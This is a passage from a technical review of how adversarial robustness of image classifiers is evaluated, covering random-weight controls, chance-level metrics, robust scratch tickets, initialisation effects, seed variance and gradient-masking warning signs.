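Most of the gain comes from having several robust networks to choose from, and BARRE adds 0.3 to 1.6 points. An attack stronger than ARC could shrink all of these differences. The saving in computation is more certain. With four ResNet-20 members, BARRE scored 46.44%. A deterministic ensemble that runs all four networks for every prediction scored 46.34% and needed four times as much computation.

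## What can an untrained network show about an evaluation?

An untrained network has random weights and has learned nothing about images, so an evaluator knows roughly how it should behave and can use it as a control. In a random-weight control, the evaluator repeats an evaluation on such a network, or on a defence with one component replaced by random numbers. The evaluator draws the random weights once and keeps them fixed, whereas some defences draw new ones for every prediction.

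The control can test an attack, a metric or part of a defence. If an attack can't change an untrained network's predictions, the attack may be faulty. If a metric gives an untrained network an excellent robustness score, the metric is misleading. And if a defence does equally well when random numbers replace a trained or carefully chosen component, that component doesn't explain the defence's performance.

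Testing components this way is fairly common in research on pruning, which removes weights from a network, and is done occasionally elsewhere. No published evaluation of a defence seems to have used an untrained network to validate its attack. The theorems that would justify doing so come from work on why adversarial examples exist.

### Why one gradient step is enough

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with $d$ input values, $k$ hidden units and one output:

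$$f(x)=\frac{a_1\,\psi(w_1\cdot x)+\dots+a_k\,\psi(w_k\cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The entries of the weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_k$ are normally distributed with variance $1/d$, and each of $a_1,\dots,a_k$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. $\psi$ is the activation, for example ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The input $x$ has $\ell_2$ length $\sqrt d$, and the sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted class.

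The output is usually around 1 in size, because the random signs make most of the $k$ terms cancel. The gradient also has a length of around 1. It hardly changes while the input moves much less than $\sqrt d$, so the network is almost linear near $x$:

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta.$$

A step of length about 1 in the right direction along the gradient is therefore enough to change the sign. This step is about $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length, or 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

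Whether a small step changes an untrained network's output depends heavily on the step's direction. In the simplest case, a random linear function of 3,072 values, a gradient step of length 2 (3.6% of the input's length) flips the sign for about 95% of random draws of the weights. A step of the same length in a random direction flips it for about 1%. An attack with a bug that scrambles its gradients would therefore fail this control, while a working attack would pass easily.

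De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) studied very wide random networks of any fixed design in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*. They proved that moving from an input in a direction chosen in advance will probably not change the predicted class until the distance is a sizeable fraction of the input's length.

### Deeper and convolutional networks

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to ReLU networks of any constant depth, provided no layer is exponentially wider than another. The required change is still proportional to $1/\sqrt d$, but the constant in the bound grows exponentially with depth. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much broader class of activations.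 The proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

Most image classifiers are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters at every position. Daniely (2025) proved in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* that random convolutional ReLU networks of constant depth also have adversarial examples. The proof uses the geometry of rotations and gives no algorithm for finding them, so it doesn't guarantee that a gradient attack will succeed. In this theorem, $d$ is the number of channels at each position, not the total number of input values. The theorem assumes many more channels than the three in a colour photograph, so it is weak evidence about an ordinary image classifier that takes in red, green and blue values.

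The other theorems are also hard to apply to a particular network, because they describe what happens as networks and inputs grow. Bubeck and colleagues' ReLU theorem requires a width of at least $d\log^2 d$ times an unspecified constant. If all the theorem's constants were 1, a network for CIFAR-10 inputs would need about 198,000 hidden units, but another condition would limit it to fewer than 100. In experiments, however, De Palma and colleagues found that the predicted scaling held closely for random networks with about 100 input values or more.

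The one-step theorems also measure changes by their $\ell_2$ length, whereas most CIFAR-10 evaluations limit the change to each pixel value. The difference matters little if the gradient is spread evenly over the pixels, as Montanari and Wu show it is in their two-layer networks. For a random linear function and a typical pixel value of 0.5, moving every value by 8/255 in the direction given by the gradient's sign would flip the sign of the output in about 99% of random draws. A convolutional network may have a less even gradient, and nobody has proved an equivalent result for convolutional networks.

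### Testing an attack on an untrained network

The theorems show that a small change to an image can alter the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. An evaluator should therefore use the untrained network's prediction on each unaltered image as the label and count how often the attack changes it. Measured against the true labels, about nine in ten predictions would be wrong before any attack.

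The attack radius also matters. De Palma and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the nearest class boundary of a very wide random network is at least about $1/\sqrt n$ of the input's length away, where $n$ is the number of input values and logarithmic factors are ignored. This holds for every $\ell_p$ norm, including $\ell_\infty$. An attack with a much smaller radius should fail because no adversarial example lies within that radius.

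Training can also move the boundary. In De Palma and colleagues' experiments, trained and random networks had very similar distances to the boundary on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 training shortened the distance by roughly a factor of three. So an attack that works correctly might break an undefended trained network at a small radius and fail on an untrained one. The safest approach is to start with a large radius and reduce it. If the attack still fails when the permitted change is several times $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length, the evaluator should suspect the attack, the code or the network's initial weights.

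An attack can fail on an untrained network because of its initial weights, since some untrained networks give nearly the same output for every input. Bartlett and colleagues proved that this happens in random ReLU networks if the depth is allowed to grow as a power of the input dimension. Such a network has no adversarial examples, so even a good attack will fail on it.

A published control on untrained networks seems to have gone wrong in a related way. Adversarial reprogramming adds the same designed image, the "program", to every input so that a network performs a different task, such as making a photograph classifier recognise handwritten digits. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein succeeded with trained networks but got poor results with untrained ones, and later teams also found untrained networks much harder to reprogram. These results suggested that the attack depended on something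 the network had learned.

In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022), Englert and Lazić pointed to the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network using a mean and variance recorded during training. An untrained network has recorded neither, and the software's defaults of 0 and 1 make the layers behave as if they were absent. Englert and Lazić passed 50 images of random noise through each untrained network so that the layers could record a mean and variance, then froze the whole network. With one setting, the reprogrammed networks classified between 72.0% and 91.8% of MNIST digits correctly, and five of the six architectures exceeded 88%.

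Those results also used a new way of blending the program with the digit, so the normalisation fix may not account for the whole improvement. But the earlier failures didn't show that training was necessary. Before drawing conclusions from an untrained network, an evaluator should check that its outputs vary from one image to the next.

### Chance-level accuracy

A network with nearly constant output also exposes a problem with metrics that measure robustness by the drop in accuracy under attack. Suppose an untrained ten-class network gives the same answer for every image, and no permitted change alters that answer. On a test set with equal numbers from each class, its accuracy is 10% both before and after the attack, so the drop is zero even though the network does no better than guessing.

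The table compares this imaginary network with three real ones from *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026). Durgule trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and attacked them using 20 steps of PGD with three restarts. The radius was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is accuracy after the attack divided by accuracy before it.

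| Network | Correct before attack | Correct after attack | Share of accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, radius 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 85% |
| Adversarial training, radius 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 89% |
| Untrained, one answer throughout | 10% | 10% | 100% |

The useless network appears to be the most robust of the four in the last column. Subtracting one accuracy from the other has the same flaw, since a drop of zero looks perfect. Counting every wrong answer after the attack as the attacker's success would give the opposite impression, because an attack that changed nothing would have a 90% success rate.

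Many evaluators attack only the images that the model already classifies correctly. Durgule did this when studying how attacks progress step by step, using 3,000 such images per model to avoid counting existing mistakes as effects of the attack. Excluding misclassified images corrects the false 90% success rate.

Testing only on correctly classified images doesn't correct the false 100%, because the constant network classifies every image of one class correctly and still does so under attack. For any model, this test gives exactly the share of accuracy retained, provided that the evaluator counts an image as robust only if the model also classifies the unaltered version correctly. The restriction also means that each model is tested on a different set of images. A model that gets all the difficult images wrong is tested only on easy ones, which is how added noise seemed to improve robustness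 in Gao and colleagues' small model.

Durgule's three models avoid the problem because their clean accuracies were all between 84% and 92%. The paper leaves open how to interpret its measurements when clean accuracy is very low. The simplest safeguard is to report accuracy on all test images before and after the attack, so that readers can recognise 10% in both cases as chance on a ten-class problem.

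Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting clean accuracy because a defence may not be worth even a small loss of it if attacks are rare and do little harm. For defences that can refuse to classify suspicious inputs, they also recommend showing how clean accuracy changes as the threshold for refusal becomes stricter, since a model that refuses every input can never misclassify one.

### Random filters and random masks

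Researchers usually test a component by removing it. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020) does this for two mechanisms modelled on primate vision and also checks for gradient masking. But removing a component may make the network smaller or change the scale of its signals. Replacing the component with a random version keeps its size and position, so this tests more directly whether the particular design matters.

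VOneNets, for example, are image classifiers whose front end imitates V1, the first area of the brain's cortex to process vision. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the front end as a fixed bank of filters, each responding to stripes of a certain width and angle, followed by simulated nerve-cell noise. The designers draw the filters' properties at random from distributions that biologists measured in real neurons, and leave the filters untrained.

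*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) tests whether those biological distributions matter by drawing the properties from uniform distributions instead. Average robustness fell by 8.72% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 46%. The biological distributions therefore seem to help, although the front end kept most of its score without them. The comparison can't reveal gradient masking, because both versions keep the same kind of filters, nonlinear steps and noise, and any masking from these would raise both scores.

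Pruning allows a particularly clean control, which keeps the same number of weights as the pruning method but picks them at random. The method's list of which weights to keep is called a mask, and researchers often call the surviving subnetwork a "ticket".

*Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) examined methods that choose a mask, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and then retrain. Giving the pruning step images with scrambled pixels and random labels did not reduce the final accuracy, so the methods were not using the data to find better masks. The finding led to a method that picks "random tickets" without using the data.

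The choice of mask can matter much more for robustness than for clean accuracy. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022) prunes language models and attacks them by substituting words. On film reviews, randomly pruned models averaged 91.1% accuracy before the attack and 6.2% under it, over five seeds. A version of the proposed method without one of its components scored 87.5% and 31.2%, so clean accuracy alone would have favoured the random masks. The random masks also did poorly on two other datasets, with 9.1% and 19.4% accuracy under attack.

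Randomly chosen architectures would be a natural control for claims that a particular network design is robust, but they seem to be less common in this literature than random masks.

### Robust Scratch Tickets

In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021), Fu, Yu and colleagues reported that untrained networks contain subnetworks with "inborn robustness", which can match the robustness of networks that had full adversarial training. The method involves a good deal of training, so the result does not show that random weights alone make a network robust. If they did, an untrained network would be a poor control.

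Fu and colleagues start with a network of random weights and never change them. They give each weight an adjustable score and keep only the weights with the highest scores in each layer. On CIFAR-10, the search repeats two operations:

1. Run seven steps of PGD to find changes that fool the current subnetwork.
2. Adjust the scores so that the subnetwork does better on those altered images. The backward pass ignores the cut-off between kept and discarded weights, so every score can change.

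This search is adversarial training applied to scores instead of weights. A network with 11 million weights, 20% of which are kept, has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible masks, so the chosen mask can hold up to about a megabyte of information learned from the training images.

On CIFAR-10, a subnetwork with 20% of the weights of an untrained ResNet-18 came within 2.08 percentage points of the robust accuracy of the full, adversarially trained network, and within 2.43 points of its clean accuracy. Choosing which random weights to keep can evidently have much the same effect as adjusting their values. Fu and colleagues similarly suggest that the positions of the weights hold most of the information that training would encode.

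The claim of inborn robustness should be tested against a random mask of the same size. A random selection of random weights is another untrained network, so it should score about 10% on CIFAR-10. Fu and colleagues' main comparisons don't include this control, but their other results also suggest that the robustness comes from the search. When the search kept more than about 60% of the weights, accuracy fell. They attribute this to the subnetwork being close to the original random network, and note that such networks "mostly make random predictions". They also ran the search on normally trained networks and again found subnetworks with decent robustness. The full trained networks had almost no robust accuracy, so the search must have supplied most of the subnetworks' robustness.

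Nothing suggests that these single subnetworks mask their gradients. They are deterministic, and the search trains them against PGD much as ordinary adversarial training would. Fu and colleagues also tested them with AutoAttack, the older Carlini–Wagner attack and a gradient-free attack called Bandits. Under AutoAttack, a subnetwork with 5% of a larger network's weights was 2.51 percentage points more accurate than an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

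A second proposal in the paper needs more caution. It switches at random between six subnetworks of different sizes, all cut from the same untrained network, which makes it a randomised ensemble. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are:

| Attack | Adversarially trained network | Random switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.73% | 77.49% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 50.19% | 63.93% |
| PGD with gradients averaged over the subnetworks | – | 57.59% |
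| PGD on the subnetworks' averaged predictions | – | 59.05% |
| AutoAttack | 46.39% | 51.92% |

The advantage of nearly 14 points under plain PGD shrinks to 5.5 under AutoAttack. Even that may be too high, because averaging can miss changes that fool several members at once. Fu and colleagues argue that the subnetworks protect each other, since an attack built on one usually leaves the others 60% to 74% accurate. The DVERGE ensemble showed similar signs of protection, but they did not hold up against ARC. No one seems to have tried ARC on the switching defence or published an independent re-evaluation of either proposal.

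### The effect of the initialisation scheme

Random weights can come from different distributions, and the choice affects how robust a network becomes. Fu and colleagues found robust subnetworks with all four initialisation schemes they compared, but the best results consistently came from a scheme that gives every weight in a layer the same size and a random sign.

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, studied how much of this effect remains after normal training. For a network with $T$ layers, they proved that an attack of size ε can move the output by at most

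$$\gamma=\varepsilon\prod_{i=1}^{T}\left(2^{t}\,\|W_0^{(i)}\|+2^{t+1}\,\|W_*^{(i)}\|\right)$$

on average, where $t$ is the number of passes through the training data, $W_0^{(i)}$ holds layer $i$'s initial weights and $W_*^{(i)}$ holds the weights that training approaches. Larger initial weights and longer training both raise this limit.

A higher limit doesn't prove that the network is easier to attack, and this limit is extremely loose. With two layers and 20 passes, the powers of two alone multiply it by about a trillion. Ennadir and colleagues give a tighter limit for small learning rates, but the evidence for a real effect comes from their experiments.

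Most of Ennadir and colleagues' experiments use graph neural networks, which classify items by their own features and their links to other items, such as scientific papers that cite each other. The attacker could add or delete links, up to 40% of the original number. Over ten repeats, networks that started with more widely spread weights were easier to attack, and success rates differed by 5 to 15 points at the larger attack sizes. Ennadir and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on MNIST with four schemes for setting the starting weights. Clean accuracy was similar for all four, but under PGD at a radius of 0.1, the best and worst schemes differed by around 60 points.

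That gap is larger than the improvement many defences claim. Some of it could be gradient masking, since the MNIST comparison relies on PGD alone and the initialisation scheme may affect the gradients as well as the robustness. A gradient-free attack on the same four networks would help to settle this. Either way, a defence, its baseline and any random-weight control should use the same scheme, or the defence may get credit for a better initialisation. Variation in scores between training seeds within one scheme is a separate question.

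### Why passing the control is not enough

Even a weak attack can change an untrained network's predictions. One gradient step is enough in theory, so the fast gradient sign method should succeed as easily as AutoAttack. But that method is far too weak to test many trained defences. Bubeck and colleagues point out that early forms of adversarial training produced networks that resisted one-step attacks but still fell to multi-step attacks. Running an attack on an untrained network can therefore reveal broken gradients or a wrongly scaled radius, but it can't show whether the attack takes enough steps or uses a suitable loss.

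The theory also becomes less relevant as training changes the network. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that one gradient step is still enough to find adversarial examples for two-layer networks whose weights have stayed very close to their initial values, even if the networks classify ordinary inputs well. In their experiments, robust accuracy rose as they let the weights move further from those values. The weights of a successful defence have therefore probably moved too far for the theorem to apply.

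Training can also create gradient masking that an untrained copy doesn't have. One of the CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's survey masked its gradients because training had made its raw scores very large. An untrained copy with ordinary initial weights would have much smaller scores, and the same attack would probably work on it. Boytsov and colleagues' front end stopped PGD only after a short period of adversarial training. To find out whether an attack works despite such masking, an evaluator has to test it on the trained defence, for example by planting an adversarial example there and checking whether the attack finds it.

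## How much can a lucky random seed flatter a defence?

Training the same defence with a different random seed might give a different robustness score. If a defence is trained only once and beats a baseline by one point, the gain may come from the method or from the seed. To tell which, readers need to know how much scores vary between seeds, and published standard deviations range from a few tenths of a point to almost 30 points.

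### The attack, the prediction and the training run

To measure the effect of the evaluation seed, Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack four times on each of four deterministic models from their leaderboard. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021) give figures for inference randomness. They put a layer of random noise in front of a network and measured its clean accuracy ten times, using between one and 16 noise samples per prediction.

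Other researchers repeated the training itself. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) trained a ResNet-18 five times with ordinary adversarial training and five times with their own method, which replaces hard labels with softer ones. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives results from three seeds for each of four training methods, against attacks that change only a few pixels.

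| Source | What changed between runs | Score | Runs | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues | Evaluation seed | AutoAttack | 4 per model | 0.000 to 0.018 |
| Patil and colleagues | Inference randomness | Clean accuracy | 10 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Wu and colleagues | Training seed | PGD, 100 steps | 5 per method | 0.13 and 0.18 |
| *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* | Training seed | PGD | 5 | 0.15 |
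| *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* | Training seed | AutoAttack for sparse changes | 3 per method | 0.2 to 0.7 |

A new evaluation seed hardly matters for these models. The attack's random choices typically changed the result by no more than about two of the 10,000 test images, or 0.02 percentage points. The software version can matter more. Croce and colleagues noticed that the same ImageNet model's clean accuracy varied by up to 0.16 points between PyTorch releases.

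Retraining has roughly ten times the effect of a new evaluation seed or more, but it is still small next to some claimed gains. Wu and colleagues' method raised average accuracy under PGD from 52.60% to 54.91%, and its worst run beat the best run of the baseline by almost two points. The seed can't explain that difference. (Under AutoAttack the gain was smaller, from 48.81% to 50.38%.)

A standard deviation estimated from three runs is unreliable. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 points and the scores are normally distributed, the estimate will fall between about 0.08 and 0.96 points in 95% of cases.

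### Ten networks of nearly equal accuracy

Much larger spreads can occur in networks without adversarial training. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. They stopped training each network once it classified at least 99.4% of test images correctly, and the final accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They did the same with networks that classified photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost.

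Le and Cao then measured certified robustness. For each of 100 test images, a program called a verifier tried to prove that no change within the radius could alter the network's answer. The score is the share of images for which it succeeded.

| Images | Radius ε | Average certified robustness | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
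| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 |

The best and worst MNIST networks differed by up to 83 points. Gradient masking cannot explain this, because the verifier calculates bounds on the network's output for all inputs within the radius instead of following gradients to find adversarial examples. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into smaller cases. Any input it still cannot prove robust lowers the score, whereas an attack's failure would raise it, so a high certified score is genuine apart from occasional wrong verdicts caused by rounding errors.

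The MNIST spread is so wide partly because the average score falls steeply, by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the radius ε. Two networks that reach the same score at radii 0.001 apart, a difference of about 14%, will therefore differ by about 30 points at the same radius. On the Mars images, the average falls by about 7 points per 0.0001 around ε = 0.0007, so a standard deviation of 6.3 points corresponds to a difference of about 13% in radius. By this rough calculation, the two sets of networks vary by similar amounts in radius.

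Adversarially trained networks vary much less, even on this scale. Wu and colleagues' baseline loses about 30 points of accuracy between no attack and a radius of 8/255, so its standard deviation of 0.18 points corresponds to less than 1% of the radius. This is probably because adversarial training optimises robustness directly, whereas ordinary training optimises only accuracy, so the robustness it produces is largely random.

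This difference weakens Le and Cao's main comparison. They looked at 11 papers on improving certified robustness, none of which gave a confidence interval. The largest gain in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, always smaller than the largest standard deviation on either set of images. But Le and Cao's networks didn't use the methods those papers proposed for improving certified robustness, and the seed may matter less for networks that do. The comparison also uses the radius with the largest standard deviation. At the other five radii tested on the Mars images, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, smaller than five of the 11 gains. Le and Cao are right that a gain from a single run is hard to interpret without a measure of spread, but their figures don't show how large the spread is for those methods.

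The experiment has other limits. With only 100 images, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so much of the Mars spread may reflect the small sample. The MNIST spread is too large to explain this way. The verifier also had only five minutes per image, and an unfinished proof counted as a failure, so some low-scoring networks may be as robust as the others but harder to verify. Because training stopped at a set accuracy, some networks may also have trained longer than others.

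*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports more consistent results on MNIST for ordinary and robust networks, each trained with five seeds. The size of the change needed to fool a network varied less across seeds for the same image than across images for the same seed.

### When the seed decides whether gradients are masked

Sometimes the training seed even decides whether a network has masked gradients. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found this in a popular form of adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give attacked images their correct labels. TRADES instead minimises

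$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\left(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\right).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how much an attack can change the network's output probabilities, and β sets its weight.

Li and colleagues trained the following two networks on CIFAR-100 with the same code and settings but different seeds:

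| Run | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network has higher clean accuracy and appears more robust under PGD, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is about half that of the regular network. A researcher who compared the two using PGD alone would choose the less robust network.

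Instability was more common with a small β, small batches of training images, a high learning rate and a dataset with many classes. The table shows how many of ten runs were unstable on CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 0.1:

| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For most combinations of settings, either every run was unstable or none was, so the settings decided the outcome. The seed mattered only where some runs were unstable and others weren't. With β = 3 and batches of 128, reducing the learning rate to 0.01 cut the number of unstable runs from ten to zero, but with β = 1 all ten were still unstable. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes, one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none at higher values. Wu and colleagues report that the original TRADES paper used β = 6, so standard settings are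 fairly safe, but not completely.

Li and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the attack used in training. That attack alters images to make the network's outputs differ from those for the clean images, and training reduces the difference. The network can keep the difference small by making it hard for gradient attacks to find changes that work, without becoming robust. In some epochs (passes through the training data), the unstable network was more accurate on attacked training images than on clean ones.

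Their test for instability is simple: a run counts as unstable if its accuracy under PGD is at least 8 points higher than under Square. PGD has access to gradients and Square doesn't, so PGD should not do so much worse. To catch the problem during training, they use a cheaper measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If $x^k$ is the image after $k$ attack steps, it is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left\langle x+\delta-x^{k},\;\nabla_x L(x^{k})\right\rangle.$$

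The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) estimates how much further the loss could rise within the radius if it kept its current slope. A value near zero suggests that the attack has raised the loss as far as it can nearby, while a large value suggests that it has not converged. In one unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102, although accuracy under PGD showed little sign of the instability.

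Some unstable runs recovered on their own, apparently after a difficult batch forced a large change in the weights. Li and colleagues imitate this by adding Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever FOSC passes a threshold. They also reject any saved version of the network whose FOSC is too high. With the same seeds, these changes raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs. They lowered accuracy under PGD from 27.6% to 24.5%, but the lower figure is a more accurate measure of robustness.

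### Choosing the best of several runs

A researcher who trains several networks and reports only the best one overstates what the method usually achieves. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected best of $k$ runs is

$$\mu+c_k s,\qquad c_k=k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor $c_k$ is 1.16 for five runs and 1.54 for ten.

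Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the baseline, and the researcher compares its best run with the baseline's true average. The table shows the apparent gain and the chance that it reaches one point:

| Reported result | Expected gain, spread of 0.5 points | Chance of a gain of at least 1 point | Expected gain, spread of 5 points | Chance of a gain of at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
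| A single run | 0 | 2% | 0 | 42% |
| Best of 5 | 0.6 points | 11% | 5.8 points | 93% |
| Best of 10 | 0.8 points | 21% | 7.7 points | 99.6% |

If the spread across seeds is 0.5 points, which is typical of adversarial training, a one-point gain is reasonable evidence when it comes from a single run, but not when it comes from the best of ten. If the spread is 5 points, a one-point gain is almost no evidence in either case.

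Spreads of that size do occur. If seven in ten TRADES runs are unstable, Li and colleagues' averages imply a standard deviation of about 4.4 points under AutoAttack, although the scores would then fall into two groups instead of following a normal distribution. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports standard deviations of 15 and 20 points over three seeds for one language-model defence.

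Reporting averages removes the bias, but a large spread still makes small gains hard to detect. If each method has $n$ runs with spread $s$, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. With five runs per method and a spread of 0.5 points, the standard error is 0.32 points, so a true gain of one point would be detectable. With a spread of 5 points, the same precision would take 500 runs per method.

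Choosing by the wrong attack is worse, because it favours networks with masked gradients. At β = 6 with batches of 128, one TRADES run in ten was unstable. At that rate, the chance of getting at least one unstable network is 41% in five runs and 65% in ten. Unstable networks tend to score higher under PGD, so a researcher who chooses by PGD score would probably pick one if it were among the runs. The same thing can happen within a single run if the researcher saves the network after every epoch and keeps the version with the best PGD score, as Li and colleagues did in their ordinary runs.

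### A published score that others could not reproduce

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 to study how robustness grows with computing power. One used the same set-up as a published model by Gowal and colleagues, a large WideResNet-70-16 trained with TRADES and a million synthetic images. The published model reached 63.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the new one reached 59.92%. None of the 320 exceeded 60.14%.

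Debenedetti and colleagues wrote their training code from scratch, using the papers' descriptions and released code as a guide. They checked the architecture, code and settings carefully but could not find the cause. They suggest that the published methods depend on small details of the training set-up.

Seed luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap of 3.66 points. If each model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the gap is more than five times that. An unnoticed difference in the code or settings is more likely. But nobody seems to have published the spread across seeds for this set-up, and measuring it would take a lot of computing, because one training run took more than 16 days on a machine with four graphics cards. Debenedetti and colleagues give no confidence intervals for this reason.

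Differences in training settings can also make a new method look better than its baseline. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) describes papers that compared methods trained with different settings, such as weight decay, which discourages large weights. It also cites benchmarks in which stopping ordinary adversarial training early matched the gains from almost all the improvements proposed by then.

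Wu and colleagues' results show how much the stopping point matters. On CIFAR-10, their baseline had 48.81% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best epoch and 43.19% at the end of training. Their own method had 50.38% and 47.18%, an advantage of 1.6 points at the best epochs and 4.0 points at the end. If they had stopped only their own method early, the advantage would have seemed to be 7.2 points. These differences are much larger than the spread between seeds, and repeating an unfair comparison with more seeds would reduce the noise without removing the bias.

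### A training method or a released model

To support a claim about a training method, researchers need to train networks with several seeds, because the claim concerns the networks that the method usually produces. If the claim is about one released model, they need to test only that model, because it is the only one an attacker will face.

In an early version of Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the top two models had 66.56% and 65.87% robust accuracy. The evaluation seed has almost no effect on such scores, but the training seed can matter. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across training runs, the gap of 0.69 points is about one standard deviation of the difference between two single runs. It is therefore weak evidence that the top-ranked method is better.

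A paper that makes a claim about a method should report the number of training seeds, the average and standard deviation across them, and preferably the score of every run. The individual scores matter most when some runs fail. If seven TRADES runs in ten are unstable, the average accuracy under AutoAttack is about 15%, which describes neither the regular runs at 20% nor the unstable ones at 13%. The baseline should get the same number of seeds, the same attacks, the same rule for choosing an epoch and as much tuning as the new method.

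Comparisons should also be paired, with both methods tested on the same images. Suppose two models score 50% and 51% on 10,000 images. If the scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is 0.71 points, so the one-point gap could easily be chance. But if the models disagree on only 1,000 of those images, and the better one is right on 550 of them, the standard error is 0.32 points and the difference is clear. This paired test shows which of the two models is more accurate under that attack, but comparing the methods still requires repeated training runs.

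Choosing the best of ten networks is legitimate if the claim is only about that network and the researcher selects it on one set of images and reports its score on another. To test whether networks that do well on some images also do well on others, Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves. The correlation between the networks' scores on the two halves was at least 0.966 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 on the Mars images. Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed may not stay lucky on new data, but with only 50 images in each half, sampling error alone could have hidden a real difference between the networks.

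## Which checks separate masked gradients from real robustness?

Averaging over training seeds doesn't help if the attack fails in the same way on every network, so evaluators also need to check the attack. Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
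- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger attack radius doesn't help the attacker.
- An attack with no limit on the change still leaves some images correctly classified.

None of these should happen if the attacks are working properly, but most of them can also have an innocent explanation.

### The logic of the warning signs

An iterative attack has the same information as a one-step attack but takes many more steps, so it should succeed at least as often. If it succeeds less often, its search has probably got stuck. In the published scores for CTRW, the defence that redraws random weights for every prediction, the iterative attack succeeds less often than the one-step attack.

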